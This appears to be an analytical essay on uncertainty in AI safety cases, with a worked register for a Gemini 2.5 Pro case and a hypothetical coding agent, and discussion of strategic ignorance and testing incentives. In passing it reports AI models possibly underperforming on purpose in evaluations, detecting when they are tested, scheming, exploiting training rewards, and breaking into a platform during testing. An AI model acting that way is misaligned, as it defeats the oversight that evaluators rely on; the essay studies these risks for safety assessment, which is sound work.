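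Nobody can list everything a coding agent might do wrong, so RobotCorp also relies on physical limits. For example, if the hardware restricts the force of a robot's arm, it restricts the injuries the arm can cause, whatever is wrong with the code. The limit would not prevent the theft of money, so the author still has to state which harms it covers.

RobotCorp can suspend the agent, but this doesn't fully reverse the decision, because code that the agent has already written will still be running in customers' robots. The company therefore plans to audit products that contain the agent's code and recall them if necessary. Barrett and colleagues were unsure whether that would work on a large scale.

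An author can respond to any kind of unknown by claiming less. RobotCorp's team found that it could not make the case for deploying the agent, so it went further and changed the decision from whether to deploy to whether to pay for more safeguards and evidence.

Someone must then accept whatever doubt is left. Feakins and colleagues explain that in older industries a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. British regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows the owner to stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The owner cannot make that comparison for a danger nobody has thought of, and can only decide how large a mistake the company could tolerate.

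### A worked register

The register below has ten rows. The first seven concern Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the last three concern RobotCorp's coding agent, though a real register would cover a single case. The doubts come from the April review and the August paper, but neither uses these labels.

| | Doubt | Label | Effect on the claim | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody has defined "severe harm" | Ambiguity | Readers cannot tell which events would prove the claim false | Publish a threshold and show the result under a stricter one |
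| 2 | "Internal deployment" could mean Google DeepMind or all of Google | Ambiguity, indeterminacy | The number of people and systems exposed is unclear | Name the teams, uses and permissions, and make no claim about others |
| 3 | The test results may not transfer to real use | Uncertainty | The tests say more about the test tasks than about deployment | Test the whole system in realistic conditions, and give a bound |
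| 4 | The model may have underperformed on purpose | Uncertainty (disputed) | The results may show only the least that the model can do | Look for evidence that does not depend on the model's effort |
| 5 | The case may or may not cover misuse combined with misalignment | Ambiguity, ignorance | Some routes to harm may fall outside every safety case | State the scope, then study the combination |
| 6 | The developer is building the abilities whose absence it claims | Indeterminacy | The claim may become false after an update | Set an expiry date and conditions that trigger new tests |
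| 7 | Too few people took the tests that set the human standard | Risk | The comparison with humans is imprecise | Test more people |
| 8 | Nobody has derived the target of 1 in 10,000 | Ambiguity (disputed) | An agent that meets the target may not be safe enough | Explain the target and who accepts it |
| 9 | Employees may change their behaviour in unforeseeable ways | Indeterminacy, ignorance | The company cannot show that it has identified all remaining risks | Weaken the claim, monitor working practices and keep the period short |
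| 10 | Nobody can list everything a coding agent might do wrong | Ignorance | An argument built on a list of failures will be incomplete | Limit the harm that any failure can cause |

#### Doubts about what the claim covers

Google DeepMind had elsewhere described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and said society should decide which harms qualify. The April reviewers could not assess a claim without a threshold, so they set their own at a loss of more than $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

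The choice of threshold greatly affects which incidents count as severe. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, so it was severe by the reviewers' definition. In August 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. That was 46 times RobotCorp's limit but less than half of the reviewers' threshold. The reviewers nevertheless cite it as a clear example of severe harm, which shows how easily people can use a term inconsistently even after it has been defined.

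Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who should decide. Tests can measure the damage but cannot settle either question.

The possible harm depends on what "internal deployment" means. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search, so a model safe enough for one research team may not be safe enough for the whole company. The row is also labelled indeterminacy because managers may extend access after the case is approved. A list of approved teams would deal with both problems if the company enforced it.

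Google DeepMind's framework has separate categories for misuse and misalignment, and the reviewers could not tell whether the case covered a person misusing a model that was also scheming. RobotCorp's arithmetic shows why this matters. The company divides its total allowance of 1 in 10,000 as follows:

- 1 in 20,000 for harms that involve human malice
- 1 in 40,000 for harms from scheming without human malice
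- 1 in 40,000 for harms from mistakes

These add up to 1 in 10,000, but the total is valid only if every harmful event belongs to one of the branches. If events with several causes belonged to none, RobotCorp could stay within all three allowances and still exceed the total. It therefore assigns each such event to the branch for its main cause, and records as a defeater that nobody has tried this rule. The rule settles the ambiguity about scope, but ignorance remains until somebody works out how the causes might combine.

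#### Doubts about the tests

The small number of human testers and the weak transfer to real use both cast doubt on the quality of the tests, and an author who hasn't classified them might propose more tests for both. That would be right for the small number of testers, because each additional person makes the comparison more precise.

Running more tests of the same pattern would do little to address weak transfer. The April reviewers found that nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness followed the same pattern, so the 11 counted as about three different tests. Most also lasted a single session, whereas a model in daily use may build up knowledge of its surroundings over many sessions. The reviewers suggest either testing the model with the tools and memory it would have in use, or narrowing the claim to the model on its own.

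#### Doubts about the future

Google DeepMind argues that its model lacks sufficient situational awareness, but the company has a commercial reason to increase it, because an assistant that understands its situation can do more useful work without supervision. Whether the claim remains true therefore depends partly on what the company does in future. According to the April reviewers, Google DeepMind expected the case to hold for immediate successors within four months but did not connect this limit to anything measurable. The reviewers recommend naming the events that would require a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in test scores or a wider deployment.

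The doubt about employees concerns RobotCorp's claim that it has identified all residual risks. Staff who use the agent every day may start to work differently, and nobody can foresee how. Barrett and colleagues rated this doubt as high severity and added that it "cannot be solved with more evidence/better arguments". They made similar notes beside a few of their other 17 defeaters, describing one as a gap in a definition that someone could close and another as needing a safeguard. They had begun to sort the doubts by the response each needed, without a formal scheme.

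The April review describes one way behaviour could change. A team gives an AI system larger jobs as its record improves, and people check its work less closely. A company could watch for this by recording how long staff spend reviewing each change and how many changes they reject. It would also have to replace "all residual risks identified" with something it can support, such as a list of the risks a named group had found by a certain date.

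### Two rows that resist classification

The possibility that the model underperformed on purpose partly fits three of the labels. It looks like uncertainty, because the model either did or did not underperform and nobody has a sound basis for the probability. It also resembles ignorance, because if the model did hold back, nobody knows which abilities the tests missed. It could even be called indeterminacy, because the result depended on how the model behaved. But Wynne was writing about people and institutions whose future actions regulators can influence, and these tests are over.

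It is probably best to split the row in two, with uncertainty covering whether the model underperformed and ignorance covering what it could have done if it had tried. The April reviewers point out that Google DeepMind did not try to prevent underperformance or estimate how much it would affect the conclusion. They suggest methods for bringing out hidden abilities and examining the model's internal workings. They also criticise the lack of proof that the model did not underperform, but it is hard to see how any developer could currently supply it.

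RobotCorp avoids much of the problem by making its safeguards less dependent on the test results. It checks the code the agent produces, and the physical limits on the robots are the same however capable the agent is. This makes the doubt less important to the claim, though the classification remains unsettled.

The target of 1 in 10,000 is hard to classify for a different reason. Barrett and colleagues record that the figure has no derivation and that nobody has assessed how confident the company should be of meeting it. The missing confidence assessment is ordinary uncertainty. The missing derivation is closest to ambiguity, because no experiment can show how much risk is acceptable. Yet everyone agrees on what "1 in 10,000" means, and they may also agree on which harms matter. Stirling's matrix does not clearly cover a disagreement that is only about how much harm to tolerate.

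A simple calculation would at least help people judge the target. If 1,000 companies each used such an agent with a 1 in 10,000 probability of unacceptable harm every three months, they would have an average of one incident every two and a half years. Customers' employees, who would work beside the robots, might find that less acceptable than the companies would. The person playing RobotCorp's decision-maker recorded no understanding of where the target came from, although the decision depended on it.

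### Why the label matters in numbers

RobotCorp claims that the probability of unacceptable harm in three months is below 1 in 10,000. Suppose it could simulate all three months in a single trial, and ran 30,000 trials without a failure. Dividing 3 by 30,000, as with disaster-free years, gives a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on that probability.

This is correct only if the trials represent real use. Suppose there is a 2% chance that they do not, perhaps because customers' factories differ from the simulated ones in some important way. Nobody knows how often the agent would cause harm in that case, so the worst assumption is that it always would. If we treat the statistical bound as a probability, which is rough but good enough here, the worst-case figure is:

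0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.0201, or about 2%

That is 200 times the target, and more trials of the same kind hardly change it.

| Trials without a failure | Bound if the trials represent real use | Worst-case figure overall |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2.0098% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 2.0010% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 2.0001% |

The extra trials do not reduce the 2% itself either. If the simulation leaves out whatever causes the harm, the agent will pass every trial, no matter how many the company runs.

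An author who labels the doubt "risk" will run more trials, while one who labels it "uncertainty" will look for a way to reduce the 2%, such as a supervised pilot in a customer's factory. If the pilot lowered it to 0.5%, the worst-case figure would fall to about 0.5%. The company could also limit the harm from unknown causes by putting physical limits on the robots. If it had good grounds to believe that these would prevent unacceptable harm in 99 out of 100 cases that the simulation does not represent, the figure would fall further, to about 1.5 in 10,000. More trials would then be useful, because 300,000 clean trials would lower the figure to about 0.6 in 10,000, which meets the target.

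The 2% is invented, and in a real case it would be somebody's judgement. A critic could fairly say that the result depends mostly on the assumption of certain harm. But an author with grounds for a lower figure can write them in the register, where others can check them. The April reviewers make a related point about systems that could cause severe harm, for which engineers typically have to show that the probability of failure is around one in a billion. No known method can do this by testing inputs and outputs alone, partly because of doubts about the statistical assumptions. At that level, even a one in a million chance that the tests are unrepresentative could outweigh everything the tests show.

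Ambiguity about what counts as a failure can also change the answer. Suppose that three of the 30,000 trials end in a loss of $50 million and the rest cause no harm. With a threshold of $1 billion, there are no failures and the upper bound is 1 in 10,000, which meets the target. With RobotCorp's threshold of $10 million, there are three failures and the bound rises to about 2.6 in 10,000, which misses it.

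A good statistician could make all these calculations without the labels, which are meant for authors who might otherwise respond to every doubt about testing by running more tests.

### Searching for outcomes that nobody has listed

Rows labelled "ignorance" are the hardest to act on, because nobody can test for a danger that is not on the list. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to lengthen the list. One group writes detailed stories about imaginary disasters, and a separate group estimates how likely each one is and how much it would cost. *Dark Speculation* calls the problem "deep ambiguity", but it corresponds to what Stirling calls ignorance.

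Their model is an American programme for terrorism insurance. In 2024, it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material in Atlanta. The description specified the street corner, the time of day and the direction of the wind. Nothing like it had happened in any city, but the details let insurers work out, for example, which insured buildings lay in the affected area.

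Carpenter and colleagues divide disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. The aim is to move events from the last group into the second before they happen. Each round has several steps:

1. An agency writes a story that sets out who does what, in what order and in what circumstances.
2. Underwriters, whose usual job is to price risks for insurers, estimate how often the event would occur and how large the loss would be.
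3. The underwriters also update their estimates for disasters that have actually happened.
4. The agency combines the two sets of estimates and publishes them with the story.
5. The agency writes a new story, and the process starts again.

The best stories also include a point where someone could have prevented the disaster, so a company or government can see where to put a safeguard.

The expected yearly loss from a type of event is its frequency multiplied by its average cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that known types of accident happen once every two years and cost $10 million each, which gives $5 million a year. The imagined disasters would happen once in 50 years and cost $1 billion each, which adds $20 million a year. An analyst who doesn't speculate systematically might still think of disasters that account for a quarter of that $20 million, and would then estimate a total of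 $10 million a year instead of $25 million.

This gap follows from the model's assumptions and is not evidence that the method works. Carpenter and colleagues allow the underwriters to make errors, but in their main analysis the errors cancel out on average. They acknowledge that nobody can check an estimate of the loss from a disaster that has not happened. If a story frightens underwriters too much, their estimates could lead a regulator to ban something fairly safe.

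A vivid story can seem more likely than it is, especially to the person who wrote it. Separating writers from underwriters is meant to reduce that risk. An underwriter who didn't write the story may find it easier to say that the event is terrible but almost impossible. The benefit depends on the underwriters being independent and better than the writers at judging frequency.

According to the model, organised speculation has the largest advantage in the early rounds, before other analysts start to think of the same dangers themselves. An agency should continue as long as the expected benefit of another round exceeds the cost of writing and assessing the story. In practice it would have to guess the benefit, because it cannot know how important the next undiscovered danger will be. Carpenter and colleagues have not tried the process on AI, and say the best way to find out whether it is useful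 is to carry it out.

RobotCorp could try it on a small scale by having one engineer write a story. In the story, the agent improves the code that stops a robot's arm, and the new code passes every test, but an arm with an older sensor stops too late and injures a worker. The company could prevent this by testing new code on its oldest hardware. The danger would then move from a general entry about unknown failures to its own row, with the label "uncertainty" and a test that the company can run next week.

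The general entry has to stay in the register. Twenty stories do not show that only a few dangers are left, because nobody knows how many there were to begin with. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who speculate may become overconfident and underestimate what they have not yet imagined, so RobotCorp would still need its monitoring and the physical limits on its robots.

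## Telling deliberate non-examination from honest ignorance

The labels in a register describe what a company doesn't know, but not why. For example, a visitor might use the shop's chat model to trick an employee out of a password. The author would label this danger "uncertainty" whether the team had overlooked it or a manager had cancelled a test of it.

The Dutch guidance is the only one of the environmental tools that asks staff to explain omissions. Historians and sociologists, however, have long studied why people don't know things, including strategic ignorance, which means avoiding finding something out, or keeping others from finding it out, because the knowledge would be damaging or inconvenient.

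### How organisations come not to know

Wynne (1984) described part of the problem in *Risk Assessment of Technological Systems*, eight years before publishing the four kinds of unknown. He examined how regulators get their figures on hazardous waste and found what he called uncertainty by strategic design. The figures pass through people with their own interest in what the regulator believes. American firms supplied much of the data on their own waste and had good reason to underreport it. National estimates ranged from 40 million to 250 million tonnes a year.

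Wynne's clearest example is the study of Japanese atomic bomb survivors. Researchers asked survivors where they had been when the bombs fell in 1945 and calculated their radiation doses from the answers. Many said they had been out of town, because exposure carried a strong stigma. When the authorities later offered survivors free welfare services, many of the same people said they had been in town, and the estimates of risk changed. Wynne thought such distortions would occur even when nobody meant to deceive a regulator. He also doubted that analysts could correct for them by working out each group's bias.

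In *Agnotology*, Proctor and Schiebinger (2008) gave that name to the study of how people produce and maintain ignorance. Proctor's opening chapter distinguishes three kinds: the ignorance everyone starts with, the ignorance that results from studying one thing and therefore neglecting another, and the ignorance that somebody engineers. To illustrate the third, he quotes a tobacco company's 1969 internal memo: "Doubt is our product." He also points out that some ignorance is useful. For example, courts keep certain facts from jurors to prevent bias, and privacy laws stop governments from learning everything about their citizens.

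Neglect can be systematic without anyone planning it. In 2010, the sociologist Scott Frickel and colleagues used the term "undone science" for research that community groups or campaigners consider important but nobody funds or completes. In one of their cases, people living near petrochemical plants in Louisiana wanted to know about short peaks in pollution. The regulators' data did not answer this question because official standards dealt with average pollution over long periods, so residents collected their own short air samples in buckets to record the peaks.

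Linsey McGoey, also a sociologist, argued in work on "strategic unknowns" from 2012 that ignorance can benefit people in authority, since an official who never received a report can deny responsibility after a disaster. *Suppressing Research Data* (Martin, 1999) counts pressure not to do research at all as a form of suppression, along with secrecy and attacks on scientists.

In *Uncomfortable knowledge* (2012), the social scientist Steve Rayner explained why even well-meaning organisations do this. People need a simplified and consistent picture of the world in order to act, so they push out knowledge that contradicts it. Rayner described four ways of doing so, which can be applied to the shop:

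- Denial: managers refuse to discuss the possibility that the model could help a visitor deceive staff.
- Dismissal: they accept that a tester has raised the problem but call it mistaken or irrelevant.
- Diversion: they set up a working group on passwords, which keeps everyone busy while the launch goes ahead.
- Displacement: they work on something that stands in for the problem, such as the model's score on a published test of refusals, and treat a better score as if it were a safer website.

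Displacement is the hardest to spot in a safety case because it produces real work and evidence. The people involved may also be sincere, which makes it difficult to divide gaps in knowledge into honest and dishonest ones.

### Ozone and asbestos

*Late lessons from early warnings*, published by the European Environment Agency in 2001, includes two cases in which gaps in knowledge had very different histories. The first concerns halocarbons, a group of chemicals that includes the CFC gases. Engineers introduced CFCs around 1930 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were neither, and they hardly reacted with anything. That stability let them drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight broke them apart and released chlorine. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that this chlorine would destroy ozone. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole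 in 1985, and governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987.

Nobody who tested CFCs in the 1930s had a reason to test for ozone depletion. After 1974 the danger was on record, and the remaining doubts were about its size, which scientists could study. Even then, institutions influenced which doubts people investigated. Wynne recounts that the US government supported simple one-dimensional models of the atmosphere because it hoped comparable results would produce a consensus. British researchers were less anxious about consensus and mostly used two-dimensional models, so they had different variables to measure and different uncertainties.

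Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported harm from asbestos dust in 1898. A government study in 1930 found that lung disease was common among long-serving asbestos workers, and regulations followed in 1931 but covered only part of the industry. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that workers at one factory had a much higher risk of lung cancer. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, a century after Deane's report. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), asbestos companies, like tobacco companies, concealed and obscured research on the harm for decades.

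The asbestos case differs from the CFC case because dated documents record warnings about asbestos from named people, while no warning about ozone has turned up in the early records on CFCs. The asbestos case also includes some honest ignorance, since the link with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, became clear only around 1960.

The agency chose, with hindsight, cases in which the warnings proved right. The files of any large company also contain warnings of harms that never happened. A dated warning shows that somebody had thought of the danger, but a reader still has to judge whether it was reasonable to set the warning aside.

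### Experiments on chosen ignorance

Psychologists and economists can directly observe people choosing not to know, by offering them information and seeing who refuses it. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Kuang, Dana and Weber, 2007) reports the best-known experiment. Each person could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. When people could see all the amounts, 74% chose the equal split.

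In another version, the stranger's amounts were hidden, and a coin toss had decided whether those amounts stayed as before or were swapped. If they had been swapped, the person could take $6 and the stranger would also do better, so there was no conflict. Anyone could find out for free by clicking a button, but about half did not. Where the interests did conflict, only 37% chose the equal split, half the share who chose it when everything was visible.

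Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, thought people might have skipped the button just to save effort or time. They replaced it with two folders, only one of which revealed the stranger's amounts, so that both choices took the same effort. They also made the choices anonymous, even to the experimenters. The share choosing the equal split fell from 78% to 22%, and 53% of people picked the folder that kept them ignorant. The experiment was small, with 54 students, only half of whom made the choices.

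Later work with far more people found a smaller effect. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. On average, 40% of participants avoided information that was easy to get, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people received the information automatically. Vu and colleagues think the evidence fits people wanting to be selfish while still thinking well of themselves.

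That explanation has a weakness. Once people have decided not to look, taking the larger sum is the obvious choice, whatever made them decide. Someone who was bored and someone who wanted an excuse would behave in the same way. To separate the motives, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, had 878 people make decisions in three settings:

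| Setting | Plausible motives for not looking | Share who did not look |
|---|---|---|
| Money for oneself or for a charity | An excuse for selfishness, dislike of hard choices, inattention | 22.5% |
| Money for two charities, with a fair option and an efficient one | Dislike of hard choices, inattention | 20.4% |
| Money for two charities, with one option plainly better | Inattention | 13.5% |

People avoided the information almost as often when they had nothing to gain from ignorance. In the first setting, about 41% of the decisions not to look came from people who avoided information only there. Roughly half of those people were generous when they could see everything and selfish when they could avoid seeing it, so only about 21% of the decisions fully fit the pattern of someone looking for an excuse. A third came from people who never looked in any setting, which suggests inattention,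 and 19% came from people who seemed to dislike hard choices. These shares are approximate because tho Pesch and colleagues inferred the motives from behaviour.

In the experiments, people often avoided information even when it was free. The experiments involved individuals and a few dollars, so they can't show how often companies avoid tests. They do show that motives are hard to identify, since the experimenters knew who had refused to look but could not be sure why. An outsider reading a safety case usually doesn't know whether anyone had the chance to look.

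### How AI companies control information

In 2025, Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, drew on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to describe four practices that can hide the risks of AI:

- Information generation: a company influences which research happens and how. The shop might pay for tests of attacks on software and none of tricks played on employees.
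- Information visibility: it controls who sees the results, inside as well as outside. The shop might send a bad result only to its lawyers.
- Perceived credibility: it affects how far people trust the evidence. The shop might describe an outside researcher's test as unrealistic.
- Information acknowledgement: it avoids recognising a risk. Managers at the shop might decline a meeting whose minutes would show that they knew.

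The shop examples are invented, but they show why a classification of unknowns can't capture all four practices. Influencing research creates a real gap in knowledge, which someone inside the company could correctly enter in the register. Hiding a result creates only the appearance of a gap, so they would have to lie to enter it.

Developers already know much that outsiders don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models did in internal tests, but publish only part of this. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds that companies increasingly keep research findings to themselves. It raises concerns about neglected topics such as how persuasive models are and how they learn to exploit flaws in their training rewards. Neither source shows that companies withhold results to mislead,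 and some of the information is commercially valuable.

The sociologist Alondra Nelson goes further and accuses AI companies of what she calls "algorithmic agnotology". She argues in Harvard's announcement of an April 2026 lecture, *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture* (2026), that these companies blur the line between what more research could reveal and what nobody could ever know. Bloomfield and Rushby draw a similar line in safety cases when they separate epistemic from aleatory uncertainty. A company that blurs this line can present its secrecy as a fact about the technology. *When the black box problem becomes the default message*, a listener's account of another talk by Nelson, mentions unpublished findings from red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave) and internal monitoring logs as things companies know and outsiders do not.

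Nelson's argument helps reviewers of safety cases question a company's claim that something is unknowable. They can ask which experiment would reduce the doubt and whether anyone has tried it. The accusation about motives is harder to support because the analysis is based on company statements, press coverage and academic literature. These sources can show that companies confuse the two kinds of uncertainty, but not whether they do so on purpose. Many researchers outside the companies also find large neural networks hard to understand.

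#### Two disputes about withheld research

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish unfavourable findings from its economic research team, such as how many jobs AI might replace. Gizmodo's *OpenAI accused of self-censoring research that paints AI in a bad light* says that at least two employees reportedly left over the conflict. One of them, the data scientist Tom Cunningham, wrote in an internal message that the team was in effect becoming the company's advocacy arm. OpenAI replied that the team's work was rigorous and that it had expanded its economic research since hiring a chief economist.

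Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, criticises a rule attributed to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, against disclosing problems without solutions. Saunders objects that the public would then hear only about problems for which the company already has a preferred answer. A company may have decent reasons for such a rule, since a frightening forecast can do harm if nobody knows how to respond. But the rule would also delay bad news longer than good news, even if every published paper were accurate.

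The other dispute concerns social media rather than AI. Court filings made public in November 2025 describe a 2020 study by Meta and the research firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs say Meta then ended the research and did not publish the result, although one of its employees thought the study had shown a causal effect. Meta replied that it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

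Both companies deny doing anything improper, but Meta's answer is much easier to check. An independent statistician with the study's plan and data could judge whether the flaw was serious, and whether the company had continued other studies with similar flaws. No comparable document would settle whether a research team has become too friendly to its employer.

### Innocent reasons for not testing

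Most tests that a company could run never happen, usually for ordinary reasons. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers had only days to study a new model, down from weeks. They often shared one connection that limited how many requests they could send. Computing costs rose as the tests grew.

Investigating even a single question can be expensive. One evaluation company considered building a harder test in which models must exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about each flaw would have cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with ten flaws would have cost up to $1 million before anyone ran it. A developer might well learn more by spending that money on other tests.

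Sometimes nobody has a valid test. By 2026, existing tests of hacking skills had become too easy for the best models, and some models could detect when they were being tested, so a company can honestly conclude that a result would mean very little. Running a test can also be dangerous. Axios pointed out that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during safety testing, so a team may have good reason to postpone a test until it has a more secure place to run it.

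Publishing a result can also be dangerous, because a detailed account of how a model helps with an attack shows readers how to carry it out. Participants in the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general insights widely and giving the details only to trusted technical bodies. They also raised the problem of liability. A developer that describes a danger before it has a safeguard may expose itself to lawsuits, which gives it a reason to stay silent even if it intends to fix the problem.

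The same fear can discourage people from writing anything down. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites legal advice from 2016 warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later count against them in court. A cautious engineer who reads that will raise the fault in person instead. The company may then deal with it, but anyone who later looks for evidence will find no record that it did.

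All these reasons are also convenient excuses. Axios quotes the former evaluator Lawrence Chan, who pointed out that companies give testers access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Chan thinks this is partly why deadlines are short and access is limited. An outside tester may truthfully report running out of time under a deadline that the developer set.

### Five states and their signs

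A question may have no published answer for any of five reasons: nobody thought of it, nobody could test it, other work took priority, somebody avoided it, or somebody knows the answer and has not disclosed it. The table lists signs that a reviewer could look for. They are suggestions based on the cases above, and nobody has tested how reliable they are.

| State | Signs for it | Signs against it |
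|---|---|---|
| Not imagined | No mention in the company's dated lists, minutes and messages, or in outside research | An earlier warning from an employee, a user or another company |
| Not testable | A written account of what the team tried and why it failed, with which outside experts agree | Another laboratory has run a valid test |
| Not prioritised | A ranking of possible tests under a rule fixed in advance, with costs and a date for reconsidering | The team ran more expensive tests of smaller dangers |
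| Avoided | Someone stopped a cheap and feasible test after a bad early result, or told staff not to write about the question | The team ran other tests that were just as likely to bring bad news |
| Known but undisclosed | Test logs, statements by staff, court documents, or a new safeguard that nobody explains | Complete logs that show no test took place |

A question can move from one category to another over time. No one had imagined damage to the ozone layer until 1974, when it became a question scientists could investigate. A test that is impossible this year may be easy to run next year, and a company that still calls it impossible then is starting to avoid it.

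Outsiders can rule out some of these states. A published warning shows that the danger could be imagined, though not that the company had read the warning. If a university runs a valid test, the question is testable. But most of the evidence is inside the company, and three pairs of states are very hard to tell apart without access to its records.

The first pair to tell apart is "not imagined" and "known but undisclosed", since the public record may be blank in both cases. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Among the general-purpose AI developers in the sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Researchers have discussed misalignment for years, so the other developers had probably heard of it. But Saeri and colleagues note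 that a company may recognise and manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose a risk and do nothing about it. The sample also left out several developers of the most capable models because they were not publicly listed.

"Not testable" and "avoided" look alike when the only evidence is the company's statement that no valid test exists. An outsider would need to see what the company tried to tell them apart. If it tried nothing, the statement may still be true, but it deserves less trust.

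"Not prioritised" and "avoided" are the hardest pair to tell apart, and access to the records may not be enough. In both cases, someone raised the question and a test was possible, but the team did something else. The cases differ only in the team's reason. The manager who cancelled the shop's password test may have thought that attacks on software were more likely, may also have been relieved not to risk a delay, and may not know which reason was stronger.

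### Recording the decision and leaving out the motive

Someone could object that a safety case should state the motive for dropping a test, because the motive affects how worried a reader should be. Suppose a team considers 100 tests, ten of which would reveal a serious problem. If the team drops tests only because of their cost, and cost is unrelated to the result, about 10% of the dropped tests would have revealed a problem. But suppose the team can often guess which tests will go badly, and drops six of those ten and nine of the other 90. Then six of the 15 dropped tests, or 40%, would have revealed a problem. Only four of the 85 tests it ran, or less than 5%, would reveal one, so the safety case would look excellent.

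The calculation shows that the selection of tests matters a great deal, but a reviewer can measure its effect without establishing a motive. If the register lists all 15 dropped tests, the reviewer can pick a few at random, run them, and compare the results with those of the tests the company chose. A large difference would mean that the gaps contain more danger than the tested areas. The cause might be innocent, since the most dangerous questions may also be the most expensive to test, but the company would have to deal with the difference either way.

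There are also practical reasons to leave motives out. Tho Pesch and colleagues found that the same refusal to look can come from selfishness, discomfort or inattention, and an author writing about colleagues has much less evidence than an experimenter. Few managers would approve a form with a box marked "avoided", and staff who expect an accusation will stop proposing tests in writing. The form can instead have a box for the reason given, which the manager can fill in and a reviewer can compare with other decisions.

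The shop's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the model help a visitor trick an employee out of a password? |
| Raised by | A tester, 3 March |
| Possible test | Twenty volunteers try to deceive trained staff, with and without the model; two weeks, £15,000 |
| Decision | Not before launch; head of product, 10 March |
| Reason given | Attacks on software seemed more likely, and the test would delay the launch |
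| Results so far | Five trial conversations on 5 March, not analysed |
| Effect on the claim | The claim does not cover help with deceiving people |
| Look again | 1 June, or after any report of such an attempt |

Each field helps identify or rule out one or more of the five states. The date someone raised the question rules out "not imagined" from then on. The description of a possible test either shows that one exists or gives outside experts a reason to check whether one does. The field for results so far is perhaps the most important, because whoever fills it in must state whether the company already knows something. Five unanalysed conversations are weak evidence, but a reader who learns of them can ask to see them.

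The entry also changes what the company may claim, whatever the reason for the decision. The shop has no evidence about passwords, whether the manager was careful, busy or afraid of the answer.

A company that wants to deceive can write "none" under results so far, or leave out the row. But a false entry is riskier for the company than saying nothing, because it has a name and a date beside it, and test logs or a former employee may later contradict it. If the details would help an attacker, the company can keep them in a restricted version and publish only that the question exists, who decided not to test it and when they will reconsider. Questions that somebody raised aloud and nobody wrote down are a harder problem. Companies will have good legal reasons to keep such questions out of writing unless the rules on liability and documentation change.

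## Rules that make untested questions visible and costly

The shop's manager can fill in every field of the entry about passwords and still never run the test. The entry records who made that decision and why, but it doesn't change what the decision costs the company, and skipping the test is often the cheapest choice.

### Why a form is not enough

Suppose a test costs *c*. With probability *q* it finds a hazard, which the company must then spend *D* to fix. If the company does not test, the hazard stays in the product, causes harm with probability *h*, and then costs the company *L* in damages and lost business. The company expects to pay *c* + *qD* if it tests and *qhL* if it does not, so testing pays only if:

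*q*(*hL* − *D*) > *c*

If *q* = 0.1, *h* = 0.2, *L* = $500 million and *D* = $200 million, then *hL* is $100 million. This is less than the cost of the fix, so even a free test would leave the company $10 million worse off on average.

Recording the omission on a form changes none of these figures, but a restriction does. Suppose the company may sell an untested product only under limits that cost it $150 million in lost sales. Not testing now costs $160 million, because the company still expects to lose $10 million from the harm. Testing costs *c* plus $20 million, so it pays for any *c* below $140 million. (If the limits also prevent the harm, the figure is $130 million.) A much smaller restriction may be enough if the test costs less. For a $5 million test, limits that cost the company more than $15 million in lost sales would make testing worthwhile.

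Such a rule is not always worth having. If $500 million is the full cost of the harm, the company is right not to test, because the fix costs more than the harm it would prevent. The argument for a restriction depends on the company paying only part of the cost. If the harm costs $3 billion in total and the company pays $500 million of it, the test is worth up to $40 million to society and nothing to the company.

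The company might also satisfy the rule with a weak test. The table compares a good test, which costs $5 million and always finds the hazard, with a weak one, which costs $1 million and finds it one time in ten.

| Choice | Expected cost with a form alone | Expected cost with the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| No test | $10 million | $160 million |
| Weak test | $12 million | $12 million |
| Good test | $25 million | $25 million |

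The company does not test if it only has to fill in a form, but it runs the weak test if it faces the restriction. A rule therefore needs some check on test quality as well as a penalty for leaving the question blank.

Japan's governance of its nuclear reactors before the Fukushima accident is an example of paperwork that did not change incentives. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research that found serious safety problems persisted under formal compliance procedures, through what the researchers called "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

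### The American chemicals law

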